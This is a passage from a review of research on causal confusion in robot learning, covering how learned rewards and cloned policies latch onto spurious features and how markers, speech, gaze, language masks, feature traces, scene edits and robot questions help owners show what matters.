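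In the Itch Scratching task, more data, a larger network and clean preferences did not help until the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had taken place. They also tried penalising policies for straying from the training data, but the optimiser exploited the penalty term as well and performance got worse.

These results all come from simulation, with computer-generated preferences and a million steps of trial and error per policy. A household arm that plans a few seconds of movement using three bounded features has much less opportunity to find a behaviour like the spin. If the penalty for being near the laptop stops at a fixed distance, optimisation can at most keep the arm outside that distance.

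### Reward confusion since 2022

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks for studying the problem. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples as the agent moves. In good runs the agent stops at the goal and the water settles, so a learner may reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. Across repeated training runs on the same task, performance depended mostly on how often the learned reward favoured the spurious goal. Two robots that start out identical could presumably also learn different goals from similar households.

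Their remedy picks the most informative runs and has the user rank all of them. It had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, but they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, with five training runs per method.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) produced a starker version of the error in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In each task, simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always the same colour during training. The figures show how often a reward learned from images ranked the better trajectory higher after the researchers swapped the colours.

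| Training | Picking up | Pulling |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 17% | 5% |
| Four tasks, with red the larger cube in two and blue in two | 53% | 59% |
| Four tasks, plus the stated reason "the cube is larger" | 96% | 98% |

Before the swap, the rewards trained on one task scored 83% and 100%. Afterwards they reliably favoured the wrong cube, whereas rewards that had only failed to learn about size would have scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Much of the improvement came from having tasks with opposite colours, before any reasons were added. The reasons were computer-generated, and owners might not give such apt ones.

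These studies all trained a reward from scratch on narrow data. Developers now also use large pretrained reward models, which score a video of the robot against a verbal instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one of these models, Robometer, to fine-tune a robot policy to open the middle of three drawers. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. On a real arm, fine-tuning with Robometer raised the success rate from 11% to 18% and the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8% to 24%.

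Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have been pleased. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for fine-tuning that keeps a policy close to where it started:

new probability of τ ∝ old probability of τ × exp(score of τ / λ),

where λ sets how strongly the training holds the policy back. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Most of the original policy's failures made little progress and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success. The policy began with 17% successes and 14% wrong drawers. If training doubles the weight of both relative to the other failures, they rise to 26% and 21%, which is roughly what happened.

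Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer trial only 54% of the time, so the weakness was easy to miss in its overall accuracy. Because the rule needs only trial runs of the original policy, Luo and colleagues could apply it before training, and its predictions held in all nine of their studies. They also repaired the reward by using software to put back every object the instruction didn't name in the images of each run, then rescoring the run on the edited images, so that a robot gains nothing by moving the wrong drawer.

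### Does an explicit reward make the error worse?

The argument that a wrong reward is worse than a wrong cloned policy rests on planning. In an unfamiliar enough kitchen, a cloned policy that follows the bowl will probably stall, whereas a robot with the equivalent reward can plan a new route to the wrong place. The difference is easy to overstate, since cloned policies went to the wrong object almost every time in the earlier experiments with swapped camera angles. But a cloned policy doesn't search for behaviour that scores well, as optimisation does, and when the reward is wrong, some of the highest-scoring behaviours are mistakes.

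An advantage of an explicit reward is that an engineer can change its weights as well as read them, and a corrected weight applies to every future route. *Asking Smarter Questions* does something like this automatically. The robot keeps its belief about the features the owner taught well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

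How useful this is depends on the form of the reward. Tien and colleagues could trace the spinning arm to its cause by plotting how the network's output responded to each input, but they already knew the true reward and had watched the arm spin. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tries to make rewards for image-based robots readable. Its method adjusts a written instruction until a vision-language model using it judges a few demonstrations correctly. The model then scores the robot's attempts against that instruction. An owner could easily read the instruction, but the model may still score attempts wrongly. Robometer also received a clear instruction, about the middle drawer, and still gave high scores for the upper one.

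Even when the list of weights is short, someone reading it can miss a mistake. If the owner in the coffee experiment were shown that the robot had inferred "avoid the laptop", the rule would seem sensible, and most people would approve it. They would see the mistake only if they noticed that the list doesn't include a person.

For a household arm with a few named features, an explicit reward still seems the better choice, if someone checks both the weights and the gaps before the robot plans with them. The case for a learned reward is much weaker when it is a neural network that scores camera images, because the robot still searches for high scores and the owner can inspect very little. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* notes that most robots today learn by cloning, but developers increasingly fine-tune cloned policies against learned visual rewards, so a robot may combine a cloned policy's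 shortcuts with a reward model's mistakes.

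## Ways for the owner to show what matters

An ordinary demonstration gives the owner no way to tell the robot the reason for a movement, so several methods add one. An owner reaching for a cup can stick a marker on it, name it aloud, look at it while an eye tracker records, or move it to show that the same reach no longer makes sense. The robot can then learn that the cup mattered and the bowl didn't, even if the two stood side by side in every demonstration. The methods differ in how much effort they require from the owner and in what happens when the owner's hint is wrong or incomplete.

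### Markers and spoken prompts

CIVIL, which Dai and colleagues built around the cup-and-bowl problem, combines two kinds of hint. Before demonstrating, the owner sticks small markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. A camera can work out each marker's position and orientation from its printed pattern. While steering the arm, the owner also says what they are doing or looking at, for example "pick up the cup" or "look at the light on the coffee machine". Speech recognition turns this into text, and a vision model finds the named objects in the video and draws a box around each.

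A marker can convey where something is but not, say, whether a light is on. CIVIL therefore splits the robot's internal summary of the scene into two parts:

φ = [φ_explicit, φ_implicit].

Training teaches the explicit part to reproduce the marker's position and orientation. The implicit part has no such target and learns whatever helps predict the owner's actions. Both parts learn from masked images, in which software has blacked out every pixel outside the boxes. The bowl doesn't appear in these images, so the policy can't learn to follow it.

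A second phase of training removes the need for hints once the robot is at work. Software paints the markers out of the recorded images. Training then freezes the first network, *f*, and teaches another network, *c*, to produce the same summary from the whole image, by minimising

Σ ‖*f*(*x*, *y*′) − *c*(*x*, *y*)‖²,

where *x* is the state of the arm, *y* the full image and *y*′ the masked one.

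The bowl is visible again in this phase, so the old error could return. If the bowl stood beside the cup in every image, the second network could reach its target by locating the bowl and inferring the cup's position from it. An optional step in CIVIL should help. The owner rearranges the objects, and the robot records images, marker positions and object names without any demonstration of the task. Dai and colleagues introduced these scenes so that the robot could locate objects in new places, but a few scenes with the cup and the bowl apart would also break the correlation between their positions. Such scenes take less work than new demonstrations.

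RECON, an earlier method from several of the *CIVIL* researchers, used similar markers. In *Human-Guided Learning for Personalizing Robot Behaviors*, Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues motivate it with the example of a robot that moves bread to a bowl in the background instead of to the plate. The person attached radio beacons to the relevant objects before demonstrating, and the robot learned a compact summary of its observations that correlated with the beacons' signals.

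### How much the hints helped

When Dai and colleagues tried existing methods on the coffee task, the robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone. They compared CIVIL with such methods in simulation, on a real robot arm and with ten volunteers.

In one simulated task, the robot had to lift a red block. In the demonstrations, the block lay on the left or right side of the table, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, whereas the five competing methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the block at the sides, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. Some of CIVIL's advantage in the middle may come from the extra scenes, which showed objects in random places. Dai and colleagues mention giving these scenes to only one of the competing methods.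 The simulator also supplied perfect object positions and boxes.

In another simulated task, a light bulb determined whether the robot should open a drawer or move a sliding door. CIVIL learned the task from 40 demonstrations. Plain behavioural cloning also did surprisingly well, perhaps because it used a smaller summary of the scene than the methods that singled out objects.

The tests on the real arm were closer to the kitchen example because the researchers planted misleading correlations. A bowl always stood in front of the cup the robot had to pick up, and a yellow cup always stood behind the button it had to press. In a cooking task, a tomato can appeared with the vegetables the robot had to stir, and a sauce bottle with the meat it had to scoop. An expert gave 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, and the researchers then moved the distracting objects to random places. CIVIL succeeded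 significantly more often than both competing methods across the tasks.

One of those competitors, Task-VIOLA, also had information about which objects mattered, yet it succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task. Dai and colleagues suggest two reasons. Task-VIOLA still received a summary of the whole image, so it had to learn from 20 demonstrations to ignore the rest of the scene. It also had to find the relevant objects again during the task, and it often lost them when the gripper touched them. Pointing out the cup may therefore help little if the policy can still use the rest of the image.

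In the user study, ten university students taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They had five minutes to teach it with markers and speech, and five minutes without. Using these took time, so the students gave about 9 demonstrations with them and 11 without. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes' worth. CIVIL then succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for behavioural cloning.

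This is good evidence that hints can help more than the demonstrations they replace, but weaker evidence about causal confusion. The other objects on the table stood in random places during teaching, so none of them reliably accompanied the target. The cup always started in the same spot, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been in precision. Eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before. The software also matched their words against a prepared list of the objects in the room, which somebody would have to make for a real kitchen.

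### Following the demonstrator's eyes

Markers and speech take some effort, but people look at things anyway. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they played Atari games or drove a simulated car. The method turns each recorded point into a soft-edged spot on the image. It adds fainter, wider spots for where the person looked in neighbouring frames, including later ones, because people tend to look at objects they are about to need. The result is a map *g* with values from 0 to 1.

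The policy's image network also has a map of sorts. Averaging the size of the signals in its last image layer at each location shows which regions are most active. If *a*(*o*) is this map for an image *o*, the training loss is

*L* = *L*_cloning + λ × average of (*a*(*o*) − *g*)²,

where the average runs over pixels and frames, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The network loses points for activity where the person wasn't looking. Once trained, it works from ordinary images and needs no eye tracker.

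The researchers tested 15 Atari games in a normal version and in the version by de Haan and colleagues that displays the previous action on the screen. Their main measure was the average improvement over behavioural cloning, which was 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% with the added symbol. Combining gaze with an existing method that randomly switches off parts of the network raised these figures to 22.7% and 32.7%. The scores for individual games give a better sense of how much damage remained:

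| Game | Cloning, no symbol | Cloning, with symbol | Gaze method, with symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 568 |
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze method with the symbol present still scored below plain cloning without the symbol. Gaze reduced the confusion, but covering the symbol would usually have worked better. In the driving simulator, the method improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. In the two games where the researchers varied the amount of gaze data, a fifth of the data was enough for reasonable performance.

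Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on real robots in *GazeAct*. They had 20 people steer a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on an eye-tracking screen, and collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. During training, a loss term shifted the attention of a vision-language-action model towards where people had looked. Average success over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Gaze worked best when it guided the model's attention gently, and real gaze did better than generic rules for shaping attention. The success rates don't show whether failures came from wrong goals or missed grasps.

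The argument for gaze depends on people looking only at what matters. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write this down as an assumption. If *s* stands for the things that should determine the action and *t* for everything else, then changing *t* should not change where the person looks:

P(*g* | do(*s*, *t*)) = P(*g* | do(*s*, *t*′)).

The researchers acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, because even experts get distracted. They also threw out recordings in which the person was distracted or performed poorly, so their results come from attentive demonstrators.

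The assumption would be even less reliable in household demonstrations. An owner guiding an arm towards a cup may well look at the bowl to avoid knocking it over. The bowl matters as an obstacle, but a gaze map doesn't distinguish obstacles from targets. If the two objects nearly touch, one soft-edged spot on the map may cover both. Owners may also fail to look at something important. The owner in the earlier example who concentrated on keeping the coffee upright and forgot about the laptop probably didn't look at the laptop much either. Training on that owner's gaze would teach the robot to ignore the laptop.

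The equipment is another obstacle. Both studies had people look at a screen, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues expect gaze recordings to be noisier when the demonstrator moves around an open room. They also say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to do without the eye tracker. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, describes gaze data as costly and instead has a vision-language model pick out the key objects in each demonstration. This spares the owner any effort, but it replaces the owner's reasons with the model's guess. That guess is probably good when the key object is a cup, but poor when the choice depends on a household's private rules. A robot can also learn to direct its own gaze, but that gaze can pick up incidental habits. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a robot capping a marker pen sometimes looked at a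 pencil pouch that had always been roughly straight ahead of it during data collection.

### Saying what matters in words

CIVIL uses speech to find objects in an image. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses written instructions to correct a learned reward function. In its example, a robot arm hands a person a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The state is 19 numbers that describe the gripper's position and rotation and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A large language model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and outputs a mask *m*, with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one.

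The obvious way to use the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, which Hwang and colleagues call explicit masking. They prefer to leave the numbers in and penalise the reward function for responding to them. During training, they add random noise to one number at a time and measure how much the reward changes:

*L*_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − *r*(*s* | ℓ)|.

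Here *r*(*s* | ℓ) is the reward for state *s* under instruction ℓ, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise added to its *j*th number. The factor (1 − *m*ⱼ) makes the penalty zero for relevant numbers. The full loss is *L*_IRL + λ*L*_mask, where *L*_IRL measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations.

In the earlier cup-and-bowl policy, *u* = *pc* + *qb*, for example, every pair of weights with *p* + *q* = 1 fits the demonstrations. If the mask marks the bowl as irrelevant, adding noise between 0 and 1 to the bowl's position changes the output by |*q*|/2 on average. The penalty on this change is smallest at *q* = 0, so training leads to *p* = 1 and the robot follows the cup.

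Now suppose the language model mistakenly marks the cup as irrelevant. The penalty then favours *p* = 0, and the robot follows the bowl. Soft masking doesn't prevent this, since the demonstrations fit either answer. But if the bowl is 30 cm out of place in one demonstration, following it produces a 30 cm error there, and with a moderate λ the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty. A hard mask prevents that correction because it deletes the cup's position from the input.

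The simulated experiments support the weaker version of the claim. Hwang and colleagues defined five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each feature, a simulated user could want more, want less or be indifferent. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained reward functions on 40 of these, fine-tuned them on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two new trajectories higher.

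Soft masking did up to 15% better than a reward function that received the instruction only as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data to match that baseline. Hard masking also beat the baseline when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. This was probably because it discarded information that the reward needed. CIVIL's blacked-out images are hard masks too, so if an owner forgets to mention the coffee machine, it is missing from everything the policy learns from.

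People also leave things out of their instructions. An owner may say only "Stay away", or just "Table". To fill the gap, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for the object that would explain the detour. On simple preferences about a single object, its interpretations included the right one 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues then checked the masks that resulted from the different kinds of instruction:

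| Instruction | Marked as relevant and really relevant | Relevant and marked as such |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many false alarms, but the model then missed slightly more of what mattered. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of what the model marked as relevant was irrelevant. The comparison with the shortest path also can't always identify what the owner meant. If a detour avoids both the laptop and the person, "Stay away" could refer to either, and the model has to list both. The comparison doesn't help with the cup and the bowl, because there is no detour to explain.

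Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories, then measured how far the choice fell short of the truly best one. With masks from the language model, the shortfall was 44.8% smaller than for the baseline. This test is easier than letting a robot search freely for high scores, which is how the rewards studied by Tien and colleagues led to spinning arms. The method also assumes that the robot already has a short list of numbers describing the people and objects around it, so it can't help with an object missing from that list.

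### Teaching one feature at a time

An older idea lets the owner add features to the list. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that demonstrations are a poor way to teach a feature because they are meant to show the whole task. A robot might conclude from one demonstration that avoids a laptop that the owner likes curved paths. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the owner first teaches the feature separately and then shows how much it matters.

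The owner can show the robot what matters with a feature trace, a movement from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, the owner places the gripper directly above the middle of the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in a few other directions and from other heights. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes similar procedures for other features. To teach "upright", the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it the right way up. To teach personal space, the person starts with the gripper right in front of someone and moves it away, going farther to the front than to the sides.

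The owner never has to give a number, which helps because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along the trace. A neural network φ learns this from pairs of positions, with the same kind of formula that reward learners use for comparisons:

P(*sᵢ* has more of the feature than *sⱼ*) = exp(φ(*sᵢ*)) / (exp(φ(*sᵢ*)) + exp(φ(*sⱼ*))).

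For an earlier position *sᵢ* and a later one *sⱼ*, training pushes this probability towards 1. A trace with 50 recorded positions contains 1,225 such pairs, so even a few traces provide many training examples. Training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

On a real robot arm, the method learned features close to the intended ones even though the traces only roughly met its assumptions. It then learned rewards that generalised better than those of a neural network trained directly on the raw measurements. Bobu and colleagues also ran a user study, which they held online with a simulated arm because of the pandemic. Novices taught useful features and found the procedure intuitive. The method's advantage was less clear when the robot had to build a whole reward from features that novices had taught.

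Traces have drawbacks that markers and speech avoid. Dai and colleagues say the extra movements are physically tiring. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as slowing down near objects, are awkward to trace. The owner must also think of the feature first, although the robot can prompt them. In one version of FERL, the robot asks for traces of a missing feature when its known features don't account for a correction.

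### Moving the object instead of the arm

A feature trace is meant to change one feature, but moving the arm changes several. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging a gripper away from a laptop can also move it further from the table's edge, lengthen its path and alter the arm's posture. If a cup stands next to the laptop, the gripper also moves away from the cup, so the robot may learn to avoid cups.

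Their method, FERRET, lets the person edit the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the path and posture haven't changed, only the moved object can explain the edit. This applies the logic of the earlier kitchen test to teaching. An edit can also express preferences that no arm movement conveys, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on the table.

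People make these edits in extended reality, a virtual scene that a headset displays. They can put a virtual robot in positions that would be dangerous or expensive with a real one. They can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

Ngui and colleagues compared FERL's original network with three new ones. The "relational" network receives a hand-built description of how the gripper relates to each object, including the distance between them, the type of object, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. Moving a laptop to the left changes this description in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so the network can learn from both kinds of correction. The two "graph" networks instead learn these relations from the geometry.

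The most relevant test put a cup beside a laptop, and the robot was supposed to avoid only the laptop. When trained on corrections to the arm, all the networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away and left the cup behind, the relational network learned nearly the right feature. The graph networks marked too wide an area as forbidden, and FERL's network couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all.

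So the edit supplied the missing information, but only one design could use it, and people had to tell that design what kind of object each thing was. The ranking also varied with the preference. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, and the graph networks were better at learning that it didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed.

The researchers generated all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so nobody yet knows whether owners would make such clean edits. An owner tidying up might move the laptop and the cup together, which would restore the ambiguity. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

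An owner could apply the same principle in a kitchen without a headset by leaving the arm's planned reach unchanged, sliding the bowl or the cup away, and telling the robot whether the reach is still right.

### When owners can't say what guides them

All of these methods except gaze need an owner who knows what they are responding to and thinks to convey it. That is easy when what matters is a cup, but Dai and colleagues note that some cues are subconscious and that complex constraints on a movement are hard to put into words. For example, someone may always set a cup down well away from the edge of the table, a habit from when their children were small, but mention only the coaster when explaining the movement. They wouldn't put a marker on the edge or trace the distance from it, because they don't notice that they are avoiding the edge.

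Owners can also forget things they know well. Dai and colleagues expect this to happen more in tasks with several relevant objects, where people may leave one out or mention one that doesn't matter. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because experts supplied most of the hints. In the CIVIL user study, the researchers had just told participants to put markers on objects of interest, and the task involved only a cup and a coffee machine.

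An owner usually can't see what the robot has misunderstood. They wouldn't think to mention that the bowl is irrelevant, because it wouldn't occur to them that the bowl might be the target. Dai and colleagues suggest that the robot could remind people and interact with them during the demonstration. This would let it bring up the features it is unsure about.

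## Robots that ask about ambiguous features

The robot could settle the case of the cup and the bowl with one yes-or-no question, by asking whether the bowl's position matters. If the owner says no, the robot can infer that the bowl's weight is zero and the cup's is one, without a new demonstration. Unlike an owner who volunteers markers or spoken hints, this owner doesn't have to foresee the misunderstanding, but the robot now has the difficult task of picking this question out of all those it could ask.

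### Kinds of question

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, sorted a robot's questions into three types. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it did the task correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation, for instance holding a salt shaker high above a salad, and asks the person to demonstrate from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the starting angle of a bottle matters.

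To find out which type people use, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people two video demonstrations of each of four invented tasks and let them ask questions before and while trying the tasks themselves. The participants asked roughly 41 questions each, and 82% were feature queries. In nine in ten of these, they asked whether something mattered, had to have a certain value, or could have one. More than half came with an action or gesture. For example, one person held a block in several grips while asking whether the grip mattered.

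In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. The robot asked a different type of question about each skill, and 72% of the participants thought the feature queries were the smartest. Excluding people who needed the question repeated, participants took about 4 seconds to answer a feature query and 24 to answer a demonstration query. But the researchers had written the questions in advance, and they describe feature queries as the hardest type for a robot to generate in a form that people understand.

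Feature queries can also accompany preference queries, which ask the owner to choose between two robot behaviours. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible. Their model of the second answer is

P(feature *i*) ∝ exp(β θᵢ |φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)|),

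where θᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, φᵢ(A) and φᵢ(B) are its totals along the two trajectories, and β measures how reliably people answer. A feature is a likely answer if it matters a lot to the person and differs a lot between the options. Suppose someone prefers a car that drives more slowly and also stays further from other traffic. The choice alone doesn't show which of the two they care about, but naming the distance does.

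Ten students answered 20 queries with the extra question and 20 without. In new driving scenes, they preferred 74% of the time the car that had learned from queries with the extra question. In a pilot, people chose between trajectories more consistently when they were also asked a feature question. Basu and colleagues suggest that their method may have made choosing easier by picking pairs that differ in only a few features.

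### Looking for the cause of a failure

A robot that has just failed has some evidence about what to ask. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. When its new owner asks for a glass mug, the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner can see that the robot failed but not whether the table, the mug's location or its material caused the failure.

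The owner first demonstrates how to fetch the glass mug. The robot then edits its image of the scene, changing properties such as the mug's colour or material, and computes what its policy would do in each edited scene. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the owner did:

minimise the number of changed properties, subject to |*a*ₜ(edited scene) − *a*ₜ(owner)| < ε at every moment *t*.

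Here *a*ₜ is the action at moment *t*, and ε is a small tolerance. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough for the robot to succeed, the material probably caused the failure. The robot shows the owner the failed run and the imagined successful one, and asks whether the material should matter.

An owner who wants the robot to handle all mugs alike says no. The software then makes copies of the demonstration that change the mug's material but not the owner's actions, and continues training the policy on them. Another owner might say yes because they regard the glass object as a cup and do not want it when they ask for a mug. In that case, the software makes no copies. Unlike automatic editing of recordings, this method lets the owner decide which properties the robot should learn to ignore.

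Peng and colleagues tested the questions with 20 people in three simulated environments. In two of them an agent navigated to a goal, and in the third an arm put one object on another. Each person diagnosed 12 failures, first from the robot's behaviour alone and then after seeing the imagined successful run. People were significantly better at naming the cause after seeing the successful run in all three environments (p < 0.001). The gain was largest with the arm, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same failure a second time.

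The researchers also assigned goals for which the changed property did matter, such as reaching the blue square and no other. Participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would presumably have learned to ignore a property that mattered.

A small pilot study suggests that the robot can't rely on owners to list everything that matters. None of the five participants picked out the relevant properties better than chance. Two included extra ones to be safe, and three left some out because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for instance, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would be a pan.

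The method suits the bowl problem because it tests what the policy responds to, whatever the demonstrations looked like. After the gripper closes on air, the search could show that putting the bowl back beside the cup makes the policy act as the owner did, and the robot would ask whether the bowl's position matters. However, the robot has to fail first, and the bowl's position has to be among the properties it can edit. In the experiments, those properties were colour, shape and whether an object was present, and the researchers gave changes of location as examples of causes that the search could not identify. A program supplied the demonstrations, and the search tried every edit, which would take far longer in a cluttered kitchen.

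### Finding gaps in the demonstrations

A robot using Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) looks for features to ask about before anything goes wrong. Merker and colleagues introduced the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* because recordings alone can't show whether a person doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. They start from the observation that people keep a feature fairly constant while they attend to it and let it vary when they don't.

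In a hypothetical example, an owner carries a mug across a table five times, and the robot averages each feature over each trip. A variance of 10 across the trips might be large for one feature and small for another, so the robot needs a baseline for each feature. ASQ gets these baselines from simulated demonstrators who care about different sets of features. Their trajectories show how much each feature typically varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they neglect it.

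| Feature | Averages in five demonstrations | Variance | Typical variance if attended to | Typical variance if neglected | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop (cm) | 20, 60, 30, 50, 40 | 250 | 60 | 240 | 32 to 1 neglected |
| Distance to person (cm) | 50, 58, 54, 52, 56 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 11 to 1 attended to |
| Height above table (cm) | 8, 12, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 to 1 attended to |
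| Tilt of mug (degrees) | 2, 6, 4, 3, 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 12 | 5 to 1 attended to |

The odds come from the chi-squared distribution, which Merker and colleagues found to describe the simulated variances approximately. With five demonstrations,

odds of neglect = (*v*₁/*v*₀)² exp[2*s*²(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₀)],

where *s*² is the observed variance, *v*₁ the typical variance with attention and *v*₀ the typical variance without it.

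ASQ then compares all 16 possible sets of neglected features. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner neglected only the laptop is about 64%. The next most likely set, the laptop and the tilt, has a probability of 14%. The robot therefore tells the owner that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and requests a few more demonstrations that focus on that distance. In Cakmak and Thomaz's terms, this is a demonstration query that names a feature. The robot doesn't ask whether the laptop matters at all, although Merker and colleagues suggest adding that question as a first step.

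Finally, ASQ fits one reward to both batches of demonstrations but assumes the owner took different levels of care in each. It assumes little care about the laptop in the first batch and a lot in the second, and the reverse for the other features. An owner who doesn't mind about the laptop will probably pass it at varying distances again, and the robot can now interpret that as indifference.

In simulation, ASQ generally recovered the right reward with fewer extra demonstrations than a robot that asked about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real robot arm. The robot requested demonstrations without comment in one condition, first showed how it would do the task in another, and named the feature it was uncertain about in the third. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how the learned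 reward changed, on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectories to 1 for the best.

| Before requesting demonstrations, the robot | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed its planned movement | −0.016 |
| named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the alternatives, but the improvement was only 0.021, about 2% of the scale. Most of this advantage came from the assumptions about care. When the researchers dropped those assumptions and treated all the demonstrations alike, the result for the third condition fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they applied the assumptions to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The request seems to have helped mainly by telling the robot what the person was concentrating on. A real robot would have had no grounds to assume this in the other two conditions.

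The participants mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and they let the other features vary more. Those who had only seen the robot's planned movement often misjudged what it had failed to understand. Even so, five people preferred seeing the movement, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance.

The study left out the harder parts of the problem. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test whether the variance calculation finds it. The researchers also told everyone to care about all four features, so the robot never had to recognise that someone was indifferent to one.

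### Letting the owner choose between movements

An owner may have neglected the laptop because it is hard to account for while pushing a robot arm. More demonstrations would then require the owner to repeat the same difficult task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, which builds on ASQ, Merker and colleagues instead use preference queries, in which the robot generates two movements and the owner only has to pick one.

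The robot first sorts the features into three groups, using the variance test and a language model's judgement of which features are relevant. It summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the weights, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then edits this distribution group by group. Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision means little uncertainty about a weight.

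| Group of features | Mean after editing | Precision after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Relevant but neglected | 0 | 0, so only the owner's answers count |
| Irrelevant | 0 | *c* × the median precision of the well-taught features |

The language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant, and *c* is the share of votes that call it irrelevant. If all ten votes call a feature irrelevant, the robot is about as confident that the feature's weight is near zero as it is in its beliefs about the well-taught features.

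The robot asks about the pair of trajectories for which the owner's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two trajectories tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the owner which feature to focus on.

Across 20 simulated cases, the edited beliefs led to 13.0% higher reward than standard preference learning after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a task where a robot arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. In that task, the simulated demonstrator had neglected the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat on the counter, standard learning still took the knife much closer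 to the cat after ten queries than the new method did.

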